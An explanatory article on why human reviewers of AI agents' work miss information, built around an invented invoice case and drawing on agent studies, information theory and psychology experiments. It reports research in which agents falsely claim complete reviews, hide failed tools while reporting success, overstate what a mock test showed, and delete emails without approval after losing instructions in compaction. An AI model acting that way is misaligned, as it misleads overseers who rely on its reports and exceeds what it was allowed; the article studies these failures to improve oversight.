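# Human review of AI agents' decisions: when reviewers make up for missing information and when they do not

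## What is a human reviewer expected to do, and how does information go missing before review?

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as file search or email, with limited human direction. Many workflows that use agents end with a human reviewer, who must approve, change or reject what the agent proposes. People call this arrangement "human oversight" or "a human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override automated behaviour. It describes a human in the loop as someone who takes part in the system's operation by giving feedback, validating output or making decisions.

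Some faults a reviewer should catch are visible on the page, such as a total that does not add up. It is harder to catch a gap, which is a fact that would change the decision but is missing from what the reviewer sees. Gaps occur because the reviewer rarely works from the source record, meaning the original documents, transcripts or web pages. Work reaches the reviewer through handoffs, in which one agent, system or person passes work and information to the next, mostly as a short text. Sometimes the reviewer can also open a trace, a displayed record of the agent's steps, reasons and findings.

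### An invoice and three agents

In an invented case, a manufacturer buys 1,000 valves a month under a contract that sets the price at €50 each. In March the two firms sign an amendment that lowers the price to €46, and someone files it as an email attachment. In April the supplier bills at the old price, €50,000 in all. One agent reads the invoice and extracts the quantity, price and total. A second opens the contract, finds €50, and passes on the words "matches contract". A third recommends payment. Nobody has opened the attachment. The accounts manager who must approve the payment sees the supplier's name, the amount, "matches contract" and a recommendation to pay. She approves, and the firm overpays by €4,000.

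The invoice does match the document that the second agent opened, so nothing on her screen is plainly false. But a reader will take "contract" to mean the terms now in force, which is more than the agent checked. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) documents the same pattern in software work. In one case, an agent ran a start-up test against a mock client, a stand-in for the real program, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent then assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. The study locates the fault between "a real action and the broader outcome the report claims for it".

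### Where the reviewer stands

Firms can place the reviewer at several points in the work, and the placement decides which gaps she has any chance of seeing.

When a reviewer must approve each action, the agent stops before a consequential step and waits for a yes or no. Mitchell and colleagues describe the "approval fatigue" that follows when prompts come rapidly and users stop paying close attention to what they approve. The invoice example shows another weakness, which would remain even if the reviewer were perfectly alert. A prompt appears only when the agent proposes an action, and the second agent never proposed opening the attachment, so the reviewer was never asked about it.

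A reviewer can approve the agent's plan before the work starts. The manager would read "extract price from invoice, compare with contract, recommend", and she might add "and with any amendments". Preventing a failure to search takes the least effort at this stage. However, the agent may depart from the plan or carry it out superficially. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

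In the story, the accounts manager signs off on a finished result. This takes little time per decision but leaves her furthest from the source record. Mitchell and colleagues argue that checking outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors. Theirs is a position paper, so the claim needs support from the experimental evidence discussed in later sections.

A later audit happens after the payment. The auditor samples payments and may have access to the emails, the contract folder and the trace, with no queue waiting. She could find the amendment, reclaim the €4,000 and stop the May invoice from repeating the error. When an action can't be reversed, an audit is mostly useful for later cases.

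### Four ways for the amendment to disappear

In the story, no agent looked for the amendment. The manager would have seen the same two words, "matches contract", if the information had gone missing in any of three other ways. The second agent might have looked for the amendment but not found it, carrying on after the attachment produced an error message. It might have read the amendment and noted the new price, which the third agent then dropped in the handoff by leaving it out of its summary. Or the second agent might have seen the attachment's title, guessed that the amendment concerned delivery dates, and written "matches contract" without stating the guess.

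*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to count such failures. It covers seven popular frameworks in which several agents work together, and sorts their failures into 14 modes in three categories, with rates from 1,642 recorded runs. Three of the modes relate directly to lost information: proceeding on a wrong assumption instead of asking (6.8% of failures), losing conversation history (2.8%), and withholding information from another agent (0.85%). The failures also include weak verification, where a checking step exists but misses the fault.

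Those shares look small, but there are two reasons not to rely on them. The runs used models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation, so the rates are out of date, though the categories may still apply. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) also points out that the taxonomy came from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. Agents that each hold private information, as a buyer's and a supplier's agents would, can fail in ways that a shared workspace rules out. More recent studies have measured the separate kinds of loss directly.

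#### Never looked for

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) report the closest experimental match to the unopened attachment in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave twelve models five file-review jobs, including a security audit of a billing service and a go/no-go check on a payments system, and logged which files entered each agent's view. A file counted as touched if even one line unique to it entered that view. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched, although all the files fitted within what each model could take in at once.

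What the agents then told the user matters more for review. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not disclose the gap. The agent admitted the gap in only about one in five incomplete runs. A language model classified the runs using the agent's reply and the log of files touched. Agents that wrongly claimed a full review missed defects planted by the researchers at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched everything.

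#### Looked for and not found

Here the agent has encountered the gap and could disclose it, but often does not. Smyth and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which Guo and colleagues gave agents broken tools, missing files or decoy sources, and found that the agents would conceal the obstacle and report success.

Permissions also cause information to go missing, even when nothing malfunctions. *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents authorized to read only part of the evidence, describes the risk of polished but incomplete answers that can come to seem institutionally endorsed as they pass from agent to agent. An accounts agent without access to the legal department's mailbox would work with partial evidence every day.

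#### Dropped in a summary or handoff

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task nears that limit, the surrounding software typically uses a process called compaction, in which it has the model summarise its work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested how often side constraints are kept when an agent's context is compacted into a summary. Side constraints are their term for instructions about how to do a task, such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm". The summaries kept 17% of them on average. In a trial with an email inbox, the agent deleted messages without approval in 30 of 100 sessions after compaction and in none before it. The summary lacked the instruction in 28 of those 30 sessions. Most of the summarising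 models were small or open-weight, so the average is probably lower than it would be for the strongest systems.

Stronger models still lose instructions, but their results may not show it. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran frontier models on long programming and research tasks. In one benchmark, the first summary dropped about one of the task's three rules against cheating, and later summaries dropped more. Yet starting compaction earlier or later made no measurable difference to the task scores of the two models with the largest context windows. Salle and colleagues' explanation is that an agent can re-read its own files from disk, whereas the rules existed only in the conversation. On that reasoning, the amendment is fairly safe because the email still holds it, but a price cut that the supplier agreed to in a chat with the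 agent would have no such copy.

Harsher compression reduces task success. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) used tasks that a model reliably solved before compression, then kept only 10% of the context. The success rate after compression averaged 56.7%, ranging from 46.0% to 68.5% depending on which model wrote the summary.

Repeated summarising does more damage than summarising once. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text-based worlds whose hidden rules fit into 300 characters. Liu compared a single agent that played eight rounds with full memory against a chain of eight agents that played one round each, passing only a 300-character note to the next. Depending on the model, the chain lost between 19% and 48% of what the single agent had gained from its history. Liu then let each agent read the full record of earlier rounds before writing its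 note, with the same length limit. On the worlds with the heaviest losses, this recovered 70% and 82% of the loss for the two strongest models. Most of the loss therefore came from summarising earlier summaries. A fact missing from one note reappeared in the next only about one time in seven.

Liu does not claim that these percentages carry over to real work, and the worlds are artificial. But the structure resembles the invoice workflow, where the third agent writes from the second agent's note and the accounts manager reads what the third agent wrote.

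A handoff can also preserve a fact but make it seem less binding. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed safety conditions through simulated office workflows. In their leading example, the first agent correctly finds that a security approval is missing, but the approval is described as a formality in the handoff note. The last agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway. Compression over several handoffs weakened or lost the condition in 97.2% of cases. When the researchers restored the full description of the condition to a set of damaged notes, the last agent recognized it in 99.2% of cases, up from 6.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. The last agent could therefore act properly once it had the information. Some of these workflows contained deliberate pressure to proceed, so the rates describe what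 can happen under such pressure.

The most useful measurement of the last handoff, to a person, comes from *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The study drew 4,799 questions from 37 coding tasks about what had happened during the work, including failed attempts, open risks and progress. A reader with the full record answered 92.7% correctly, compared with 52.0% for a reader with only the agent's accumulated reports. The readers were language models, so the 52.0% reflects what could be answered from the reports, not how attentively a person would read them. Some questions concerned things a supervisor doesn't need to know, but the gap was still 36 percentage points among those that two models independently judged relevant to supervision.

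Two human annotators then sorted a sample of the unrecovered facts. In the largest group, 55% by one annotator's labels and 59% by the other's, the report mentioned the fact but without enough detail to answer the question. "Matches contract" is an example, because it mentions the comparison but not which documents the agent compared. Adding a bare mention of a fact to a report did not detectably improve recovery, but adding the evidence improved it by 19 percentage points over mention alone.

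A report can be short and still give the reviewer enough information. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that agents' reports on 5,115 coding sessions mentioned only 9.4% of the actions taken, but it notes that a report covering every action would be as long as the log. The reviewer needs only the few facts that are relevant to the decision, and the agent has to recognise them.

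#### Replaced by an unstated guess

A missing fact is probably hardest to spot when a guess has taken its place. Guesses also persist once written down. In Liu's chains, false statements were rare, but the two strongest models repeated them in the next note in 60% and 49% of cases and corrected them in only 16% and 20%.

### Omitted content and omission errors

The word "omission" has two meanings in this literature. Omitted content is information left out of a document or report, which is a fault in the output. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* uses "omission" in this sense, for the share of actions that a report does not mention, and Smyth and colleagues use it for reviews that do not disclose which files went unread. An omission error is a person's failure to act because an automated aid did not prompt them. A commission error is a person's acceptance of wrong automated advice.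 Researchers link both errors to automation bias, the tendency to rely on an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself.

Omitted content can lead to a commission error or an omission error, depending on how the firm has set up the review. The accounts manager made a commission error when she followed the recommendation to pay. Suppose instead that the firm's software pays every invoice after two days unless somebody objects. With the same amendment missing, she sees no warning and does not object, so the money goes out and she has made an omission error.

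### The assumption in five steps

A firm that relies on its reviewer to make up for missing information is assuming five things about her at once.

1. The gap is detectable. Something the manager sees or already knows would have to be different if an amendment existed. She might remember the March negotiation, or the screen might list an attachment as unopened.
2. She notices it. The clue has to register during an ordinary working day, next to a label that suggests someone has already done the check.
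3. She can obtain the fact. She needs access to the email, or an agent or colleague who knows the answer.
4. She has the time and the authority to act. A manager with 200 invoices to clear by noon may lack the first, and one who needs a director's consent to hold a payment may lack the second.
5. She decides better as a result. Having read the amendment she should ask for a corrected invoice. She could also misread the date on which it takes effect and reject a bill that was right.

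All five must hold, so the chance that review repairs a gap by this route is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(repair) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4)

If each of the five steps succeeds nine times in ten, given the ones before it, the chance that all five succeed is about 0.59. If the gap is undetectable, the chance is zero, and giving the manager more time or better training will not change that. She might still happen to stop the payment for an unrelated reason.

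Which step is likely to fail depends on how the fact went missing. If an agent read the amendment and a later summary dropped it, the third step may be easy. The coding agents in the study by Xu and colleagues correctly answered 93.6% of direct questions about their own work, so a manager who thought to ask would have a good chance of learning the new price. If the agent never opened the attachment, it has no information to answer with, and she would have to check the email herself. If the agent guessed without saying so, the second step is the one likely to fail, because "matches contract" gives her no reason to ask.

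## What can a reviewer recover in principle?

Suppose the accounts manager never tires, reads every word and reasons perfectly, but sees only what the agents pass to her. The data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, still limits how well she can do, because processing data cannot add information about the thing the data describe. A summary can therefore hold at most as much information about a case as the record behind it.

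### The data processing inequality

Let Y be the fact that decides the case, here whether an amendment applies to the invoice. Let C be the source record (the contract, the emails, the attachments) and M the account that the agents write from it. The agents know about Y only through C, so the three form a chain, Y → C → M. Mutual information, written I(Y; M), measures in bits how much seeing M reduces uncertainty about Y. The inequality is

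I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Xie, in *Lecture 4*, of a university course on information theory, proves it by splitting the information in the record and the account together in two ways:

I(Y; C, M) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; C | M) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; M | C)

The last term is zero, because someone who has the whole record learns nothing more about the amendment from an account derived from it. I(Y; C | M) cannot be negative, so the inequality follows. It is also the exact amount of information lost, which is what someone who has read the account could still learn about the amendment from the record.

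Sometimes a summary loses no relevant information. In Xie's example, the number of heads in a series of coin tosses is as good as the full sequence for estimating the coin's bias. Statisticians call such a summary sufficient. A note reading "€46 per valve under the March amendment" would be sufficient for deciding what to pay, however many emails it left out.

Suppose that 10% of invoices have an amendment and that the source record always shows whether an invoice has one. Before reading anything, the manager has 0.47 bits of uncertainty per invoice about whether it has an amendment, and the source record removes all of it. The agents' account removes 0.39 bits if they report nine in ten amendments and 0.19 bits if they report half. If they write "matches contract" on every invoice, amended or not, their account removes none.

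The same limit applies to errors. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies the inequality to messages between agents. Someone with the full record could imitate any rule that a reader applies to a summary by writing the same summary and then applying the rule. The lowest achievable error is therefore never higher with the record than with the summary. If the agents report half the amendments, the manager's best guess is that an invoice with no reported amendment has none, and she will be wrong about 5% of all invoices.

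All this concerns the information available to an ideal reader. Tran and Kiela add that a reader may do better with a good summary than with a full record used badly. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code, which contain plenty of information about an opponent's plans in the classical sense, but none that a reader can use until someone decrypts them. For a reader with limited capacity, processing can create usable information. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models agents' work and separates the benefit of having less to read from the harm a summary does. The "handoff tax" is any harm that the model finds after accounting for the reduced reading. A one-page summary of an 80-page contract probably helps the manager with the points it covers, but not with an amendment that no agent opened.

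The chain also shows where she could get help. She can infer more from M, including from what it leaves out, add knowledge that never passed through the agents, or go back to C.

### Inference from silence

If the agents usually report amendments, the absence of a report is evidence that there is none. How strong the evidence is depends on how often they report the ones that exist. Assume that they never report an amendment that does not exist. With p for the share of invoices that have an amendment and r for the share of those that the agents report, Bayes' rule gives

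P(amendment | silence) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

With p at 10% and r at 90%, the chance that an invoice with no reported amendment was in fact amended is 0.01 / 0.91, or 1.1%. With r at 50%, it is 0.05 / 0.95, or 5.3%. Allowing for false reports changes these figures little but makes the reports less reliable. If agents report half the amendments and also falsely report one on 5% of the unamended invoices, an invoice with no report has a 5.5% chance of having been amended, and only 53% of reported amendments are real.

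This inference does not violate the inequality, since silence is a possible value of M. But the manager needs to know the reporting rate, which is not on her screen. If she believes it is 90% when it is 50%, she underestimates the risk by a factor of almost five. To learn the true rate, the firm would have to check a sample of invoices against the full record.

A single average reporting rate can also mislead the reviewer. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) follows evidence through the software that surrounds a model and finds that losses depend systematically on how the rule for cutting text interacts with the shape of the data. Suppose that 90 of 100 amendments are in the contract folder, where the agents find them all, and the other ten arrive as email attachments, which the agents never open. The average reporting rate is 90%. But if a supplier sends every amendment by email,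 the lack of a reported amendment is no evidence that none exists. If the chance of an amendment was 10% beforehand, it is still 10%, about nine times what the average rate implies.

The manager also cannot tell from silence alone which invoices have an unreported amendment. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) studies handoffs in which a fact is passed on without the restriction on its use, and notes that the next agent cannot tell that a restriction ever applied. At a reporting rate of 50%, 950 of 1,000 invoices would have no reported amendment, but 50 of those would have been amended. Even if the manager knows this, she needs information from another source to identify the 50. Experiments on missing information also suggest that people infer too little from silence.

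### Private information

Private information means relevant facts that the reviewer has and the automated system does not. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare state the underlying theorem under the label "more data, more info". With H for what the manager knows herself,

I(Y; M, H) ≥ I(Y; M)

The record sets no ceiling here, because H reached her by another path.

Suppose she remembers discussing prices with the supplier in March, and would remember such talks for 60% of the invoices with an amendment and 5% of those without, whether or not the agents reported anything. The memory then multiplies the odds of an amendment by 12. If the agents report half of all amendments and reported none for this invoice, the probability of an amendment rises from 5.3% to 40%.

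Evidence has this effect only when it is new. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One positive finding means a 6.5% chance of disease, and two mean an 83.1% chance if the doctor and the system used independent evidence. If both reacted to the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second positive would add nothing and the chance would still be 6.5%, but anyone who treated the findings as independent would put it at 83.1%.

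Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. They measure the redundancy with an overlap coefficient, the share of the AI system's cues that the human already has. The accounts manager would make this mistake if she opened the same contract as the agent, found €50 and took it as confirmation. She would have checked that the agent read the page correctly, but the agent's error was that it looked no further than that page.

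How often reviewers hold useful private information is an empirical question, for which later sections give measurements.

### Returning to the source record

A manager who opens the record has C instead of M, and so has everything the account lost. In Liu's chains of agents, one of the strongest models included 47% of the facts about a world in its notes when it wrote from the full record, but 24% in notes of the same length when it had only the previous note and its own latest round. Telling the writers to record their evidence, or to keep a ledger of what they had confirmed and what was still unresolved, changed little, so at least in those artificial worlds, a better handoff format did not make up for lack of access to the record.

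A second checker likewise adds information only if it looks somewhere the first did not. *PACE* (2026) discusses Tran and Kiela's bound and notes that systems of several agents can escape it when a task calls for separate contexts or external tools. An agent that searches the mailbox brings in new data, while one that only rereads the words "matches contract" is still subject to the bound.

The record may also be incomplete. If the supplier agreed to the lower price by telephone and nobody wrote it down, the manager cannot learn this from C, however carefully they read it. They would need to have been on the call or to ask someone who was.

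### A thousand payments

Take 1,000 payments, of which 100 have an amendment, and suppose the agents report 50 of those and miss the other 50. The manager notices half of the 50 gaps. She can retrieve the missing fact in 80% of the cases she notices, and she acts correctly in 90% of the cases where she has retrieved it:

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36

She catches 36% of the gaps, so she stops 18 wrong payments and 32 go out. (The three fractions condense the five steps set out earlier; a gap that leaves no clue counts here as one she does not notice.)

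She could improve most by noticing more gaps. If she acted correctly every time instead of nine times in ten, she would stop two more payments. If she noticed three quarters of the gaps instead of half, she would stop nine more. If she searched the mailbox for every silent invoice, whether or not she noticed a gap, she would stop 36 of the 50 payments at the same rates of retrieval and action.

Firms often add a second reviewer. If the second reviewer's misses are independent of the first's, she catches 36% of the 32 wrong payments that the first reviewer missed, and about 20 go out. If both reviewers miss the same cases because they read the same summary, all 32 go out.

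The true number may well lie between these figures. Suppose that 25 of the gaps leave a clue on the screen that any reviewer could notice and the other 25 leave none. The first reviewer stops 18 of the 25 with a clue. The second checks the remaining seven and stops about five, so 27 wrong payments go out. Adding more reviewers will not bring that number below 25.

Safety engineers estimate this dependence. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) has five levels of dependence between one human action and the next, from zero to complete, each with its own equation for the chance that the later action fails. Yang and Park set out to revise these equations in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. A firm that multiplies its two reviewers' miss rates assumes zero dependence, which is hard to defend when both reviewers read the same summary.

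### When review is worth its cost

Review is worth having when the expected loss it prevents exceeds the cost of the review and of its false alarms:

gaps caught × loss per gap > cost of reviewing + false alarms × cost per false alarm

In the example, each missed amendment costs €4,000, so catching 18 saves €72,000. Suppose the manager spends three minutes on each of the 1,000 payments at €40 an hour, for a total of €2,000. Suppose she also wrongly holds 2% of the 950 sound payments, and each of those 19 costs €300 in staff time and lost discounts, or €5,700 in total. Review then costs €7,700 and saves about nine times that amount. It would break even if each missed amendment cost about €430 on average.

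Review is less worthwhile when agents report more of the amendments. If they reported 90%, only ten gaps would remain. The manager would catch between three and four of them, and the break-even loss would rise to about €2,200. A second reviewer who misses the same cases as the first would add €2,000 in reading time, plus the cost of any false alarms she raises, without preventing any further losses.

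In 1986, W. Edwards Deming, the writer on quality control, proposed a rule for choosing between inspecting everything a factory makes and inspecting nothing (discussed on Michel Baudin's blog, 2017). Inspecting everything is worthwhile if the share of defective items is above a threshold, which is the cost of inspecting one item divided by the cost of letting a defect through. For the invoices, the threshold is €2 divided by €4,000, or 0.05%, far below the 5% of payments that hide a gap. But this calculation assumes that inspection always finds the defect. With a 36% catch rate and the false alarms above, the threshold is about ten times higher, at just over 0.5%.

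The same reasoning can guide a decision on one invoice. When the agents report half the amendments, an invoice with no reported amendment carries an expected loss of 5.3% of €4,000, or about €211. Holding it without further evidence would cost about €284 on average, because most such invoices are sound. The lack of a report therefore doesn't justify a hold, but it does justify a six-minute mailbox search, which costs €4. These amounts are invented, and a search that needs another department's permission could cost far more.

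### Measuring what each party knows

The calculations so far take the manager's abilities as given. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, offer a way to estimate from past decisions how much useful information a person and an AI system each hold. Their framework starts with a decision d, an unknown state of the world ω and a payoff S(d, ω). A signal V is anything that the decision-maker can observe, including someone else's decision. R(V) is the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees V, knows how V and ω are statistically related, and chooses the best decision each time. R(∅) is the payoff of the best fixed decision with no signal at all. Two definitions follow:

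IV(V) = R(V) − R(∅)

ACIV(V; D) = R(D ∪ V) − R(D)

IV is the information value of the signal V. ACIV, the agent-complementary information value, is what V could add to the information already in somebody's decisions D. The reasoning is that any information people use must eventually show up as variation in what they decide. ACIV can measure what an AI system's predictions could add to human decisions, or what human decisions could add to the predictions. An instance-level version measures the value of one particular signal, such as a recollection about this supplier, in one kind of case.

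The table applies the definitions to the invoices. In this example, the agents report half the amendments, each overpayment causes a loss of €4,000, and each sound payment that is held causes a loss of €300.

| Information available | Best policy | Expected loss per payment |
|---|---|---|
| None | Hold every payment | €270 |
| The agents' account | Pay the silent invoices as billed | €200 |
| The account and the manager's memory | Also hold silent invoices where she remembers price talks | €93.50 |
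| The source record | Pay the correct price | €0 |

The account has an information value of €70 per payment. On top of it, her memory is worth €106.50 and the source record €200.

To estimate such values, a firm needs past cases with known outcomes. It trains one model to predict the outcome from the decisions alone and another to predict it from the decisions plus the signal. It then works out the best action under each prediction and compares the payoffs.

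Guo and colleagues tested the idea on 421 people who estimated house prices, first alone and then with an AI model's prediction. They built two models of nearly equal accuracy, but one used two features whose meaning the researchers had hidden from the participants. That model had more than twice the complementary value. It reduced people's errors by 6.24 percentage points, only slightly more than the other model's 5.96. The gap widened to 6.94 against 5.31 when the screen highlighted where the model had information that participants lacked. The researchers created the model's advantage by design, so the study is a proof of concept.

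Their reanalysis of an earlier study on detecting faked videos, however, suggests that people used only part of the information in an AI system's predictions. The predictions held about 65% of the available information value, and unaided human judgements held about 15%. When people saw the predictions, their judgements held only 30%.

The framework measures what an ideal decision-maker could gain, as *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), an earlier version of the approach, acknowledges. It also covers only recorded signals, so it would miss an unrecorded telephone call. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) suggest a partial remedy, which is to compare the ideal payoff from the system's data alone with the ideal payoff from those data plus people's own decisions. If adding the decisions raises the payoff, people are using information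 that the data lack. An employer could run this test on past payments if it had logged its reviewers' judgements before they saw the agents' recommendation.

They also prove that an explanation computed from a record and a prediction adds nothing for an ideal reader who has both. It can benefit real people only by helping them use the information they already have. In one experiment on spotting deceptive hotel reviews, three kinds of explanation raised accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the smallest gain came from highlighting words at random. An agent's explanation of "matches contract" might likewise make the manager more careful, but it cannot include an amendment that the agent never read.

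In practice, people can gain much less than these ideal values. In the model by Amin and colleagues, the gain from AI advice equals the value of its new information minus the loss from misusing it, so people decide worse with the advice than without it when the loss is larger. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate two sources of such losses: following the advice too often or too rarely, and failing to tell which cases call for it. For example, two accounts managers could each let 32 wrong payments through, one because she approves nearly everything and the other because she rejects about the right number of invoices but often the wrong ones. Telling the second manager to be more sceptical would only add false alarms.

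## Why do people overlook missing information, alone and when combining reports?

When agents don't mention something, an ideal reader treats that as evidence that it doesn't exist, and gives the evidence more weight the more often the agents report what does exist. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have tested how closely people match this ideal, mostly in short tasks where the researcher controls what is missing. Many participants reason as if the information they were given were complete. Why they do so matters to a firm, because a manager who never considers that there might be an amendment needs different help from one who considers it but misjudges how likely it is.

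### Branches missing from a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to list the ways a system can fail, grouped into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used one for a car that fails to start. The full tree had seven main branches, including the battery, ignition system, fuel system and vandalism, and the last branch was "all other problems". The researchers asked people, including experienced mechanics, to imagine 100 cases of a car not starting and say how many belonged under each branch. Other participants did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches.

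Removing a branch from the diagram doesn't make the fault any rarer, so people should move its cases to "all other problems". If people with the full tree put 40 cases under the three branches that the shorter tree omits and 8 under "all other problems", people with the shorter tree should put 48 under "all other problems". The mechanics moved only about half of the cases they should have. In this example, they would put 28 under "all other problems" and spread the other 20 over the remaining branches. People outside the trade moved even fewer, so expertise helped. But even the mechanics, who knew about flat batteries and faulty ignitions from their daily work, underrated problems when the diagram left them out.

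*Fault Trees* also reports that adding detail to the tree had only small effects, whereas splitting one branch into two made people think it was more important. Splitting one check into several on an approval screen might have a similar effect. Three lines reading "unit price matches", "quantity matches" and "total matches" could look like a more thorough check than "matches contract", even though all three come from the same outdated page. This extrapolates from cars to invoices, but it would be easy to test.

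Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate three explanations for errors like the mechanics': availability, ambiguity and credibility. Availability means that the missing causes don't come to mind. Ambiguity means that the borders between branches are vague, so when the battery branch is removed, someone might file a flat battery under "starting system" without having overlooked it. Credibility means that people assume whoever drew the tree would have included anything important. Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the cover story was, and separately observed which causes people could produce themselves.

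The remedy depends on the explanation. If the accounts manager doesn't think of amendments, a reminder could help. If she thinks of them but trusts the screen's designers to have covered them, she needs to know what the agents did not open.

### Numbers that never reach the screen

People judging a fault tree have to guess why something might be missing from it. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) removed that uncertainty by telling participants the exact rule that determined what they would see. Participants could start the task only after they had correctly answered questions about the rule.

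In each task, a computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. Participants saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the side they had guessed, adding numbers from the other side only if needed to reach a total of three. It hid the rest. Anyone who had guessed "above" could therefore work out that each hidden number was 50, 70 or 90, with an average of 70.

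In one task, participants saw 150, typically guessed "above", and then saw 110, 150 and 110. Two numbers were missing, so the best estimate was

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

Someone who averages only the visible numbers gets 520 / 4 = 130. The median answer in the main group of 74 people was 120. A control group of 38 people had the same information, except that the screen also displayed a 70 for each unseen low number. Their median answer was 110. The two groups' answers differed in the same direction in all eight tasks.

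Enke expresses the error as a number χ:

estimate = (1 − χ) × correct estimate + χ × average of the visible numbers + random error

A person who corrects fully for the unseen numbers has a χ of 0, and one who ignores them has a χ of 1. The main group scored between 0.4 and 0.6 higher than the control group, depending on the statistical method. Few people corrected about halfway. Just over half of the participants who faced selected numbers answered consistently enough to classify, and 87% of those were at exactly 0 or 1. The less consistent participants also tended to ignore the unseen numbers. If reviewers behave the same way, a firm's average catch rate could combine some people who routinely allow for unseen documents with others who never do.

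#### Not thinking of the numbers, or not knowing what to do with them

Most participants had the skill to correct their estimates. When Enke asked directly for the average of ten draws that were all above 100, or all below it, almost 80% gave the right answer.

In another version of the task, chance alone decided which numbers appeared. Participants saw four of eight draws and only had to count each unseen number as 100, the average of all possible draws. Many again averaged only the four they could see, and the pattern of errors was statistically indistinguishable from the original one. The difficulty of reasoning about a biased sample therefore cannot explain most of the error, and many people did not think of the unseen numbers.

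Participants were less likely to correct for missing numbers when the visible ones took more effort to process. In a further comparison, every low number was a 70, so anyone who had guessed "above" knew exactly what was missing. Some participants saw awkward high numbers, such as 150, 104, 148 and 114, while others saw 130 four times. The correction was equally easy in both cases, but χ was roughly 0.25 to 0.3 lower with the simple numbers. Reducing the number of draws from six to two had a similar effect. Participants with the harder arithmetic also spent longer on it. By the same logic, an accounts manager reconciling forty lines of odd totals has less attention left to consider whether the contract has changed.

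#### A hint worked better than practice

Enke added one sentence to the instructions and the screen, asking participants to also pay attention to the draws the computer was not showing them. The median χ fell from 0.50 to 0.10 and the mean from 0.50 to 0.30. The effect was large, but a good part of the error remained.

The participants who read that hint knew how many numbers were missing and roughly how large they were, but a manager who reads "consider documents not shown" on every invoice knows neither. Nineteen times in twenty, she would find nothing if she looked. The hint might lose its effect after the first few dozen invoices, but the experiment had only eight tasks, too few to show whether this would happen.

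Practice did not help. One group first did six similar tasks and learned the true averages and what they would have earned, but then made the same errors as everyone else. More time would also help little. Participants took 48 seconds per task on average, and slower ones did slightly better. Even if the extra time was the cause, a person would need about four more minutes per task to go from completely ignoring the missing information to fully correcting for it.

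In an earlier set of experiments, Enke showed participants the estimates of two other people who had seen the same selected numbers. Participants could then revise their own estimates, but they mostly did not. This is discouraging for firms that rely on a second reviewer, because a reviewer who allows for missing documents may fail to persuade a colleague who doesn't, at least if they share only their verdicts.

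#### Learning from outcomes

Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong evidence of the same neglect in a setting closer to business, an investment game in which people could learn from others' results. In such a setting, projects that nobody funds produce no results, so the visible projects look better than the typical one. The error was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated, presumably because they chose better projects, which made the visible results look even better. It was milder when the investors' information was more closely correlated.

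A supplier complains when the firm underpays an invoice but has little reason to say anything when the firm overpays because of a missed amendment. A manager who judges her agents by the complaints that reach her would therefore see few of the errors that cost the firm money.

### Silence from someone who gains by it

The computer in the number task followed a fixed rule, whereas in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), a person held the information and could choose whether to disclose it.

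Economic theory predicts that nobody should misread such silence. Suppose a sender holds a whole number from 1 to 5 and can either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The sender earns more when the receiver guesses higher, and the receiver earns more for an accurate guess. If receivers respond to silence by guessing 3, senders with a 4 or a 5 will reveal their number. The silent senders then hold 1, 2 or 3, so the better guess is 2. A sender with a 3 now gains by revealing it, which leaves only 1 and 2 and lowers the guess to 1.5. A sender with a 2 then reveals it too, and only a sender with a 1 has no reason to do so. Economists call this process unravelling.

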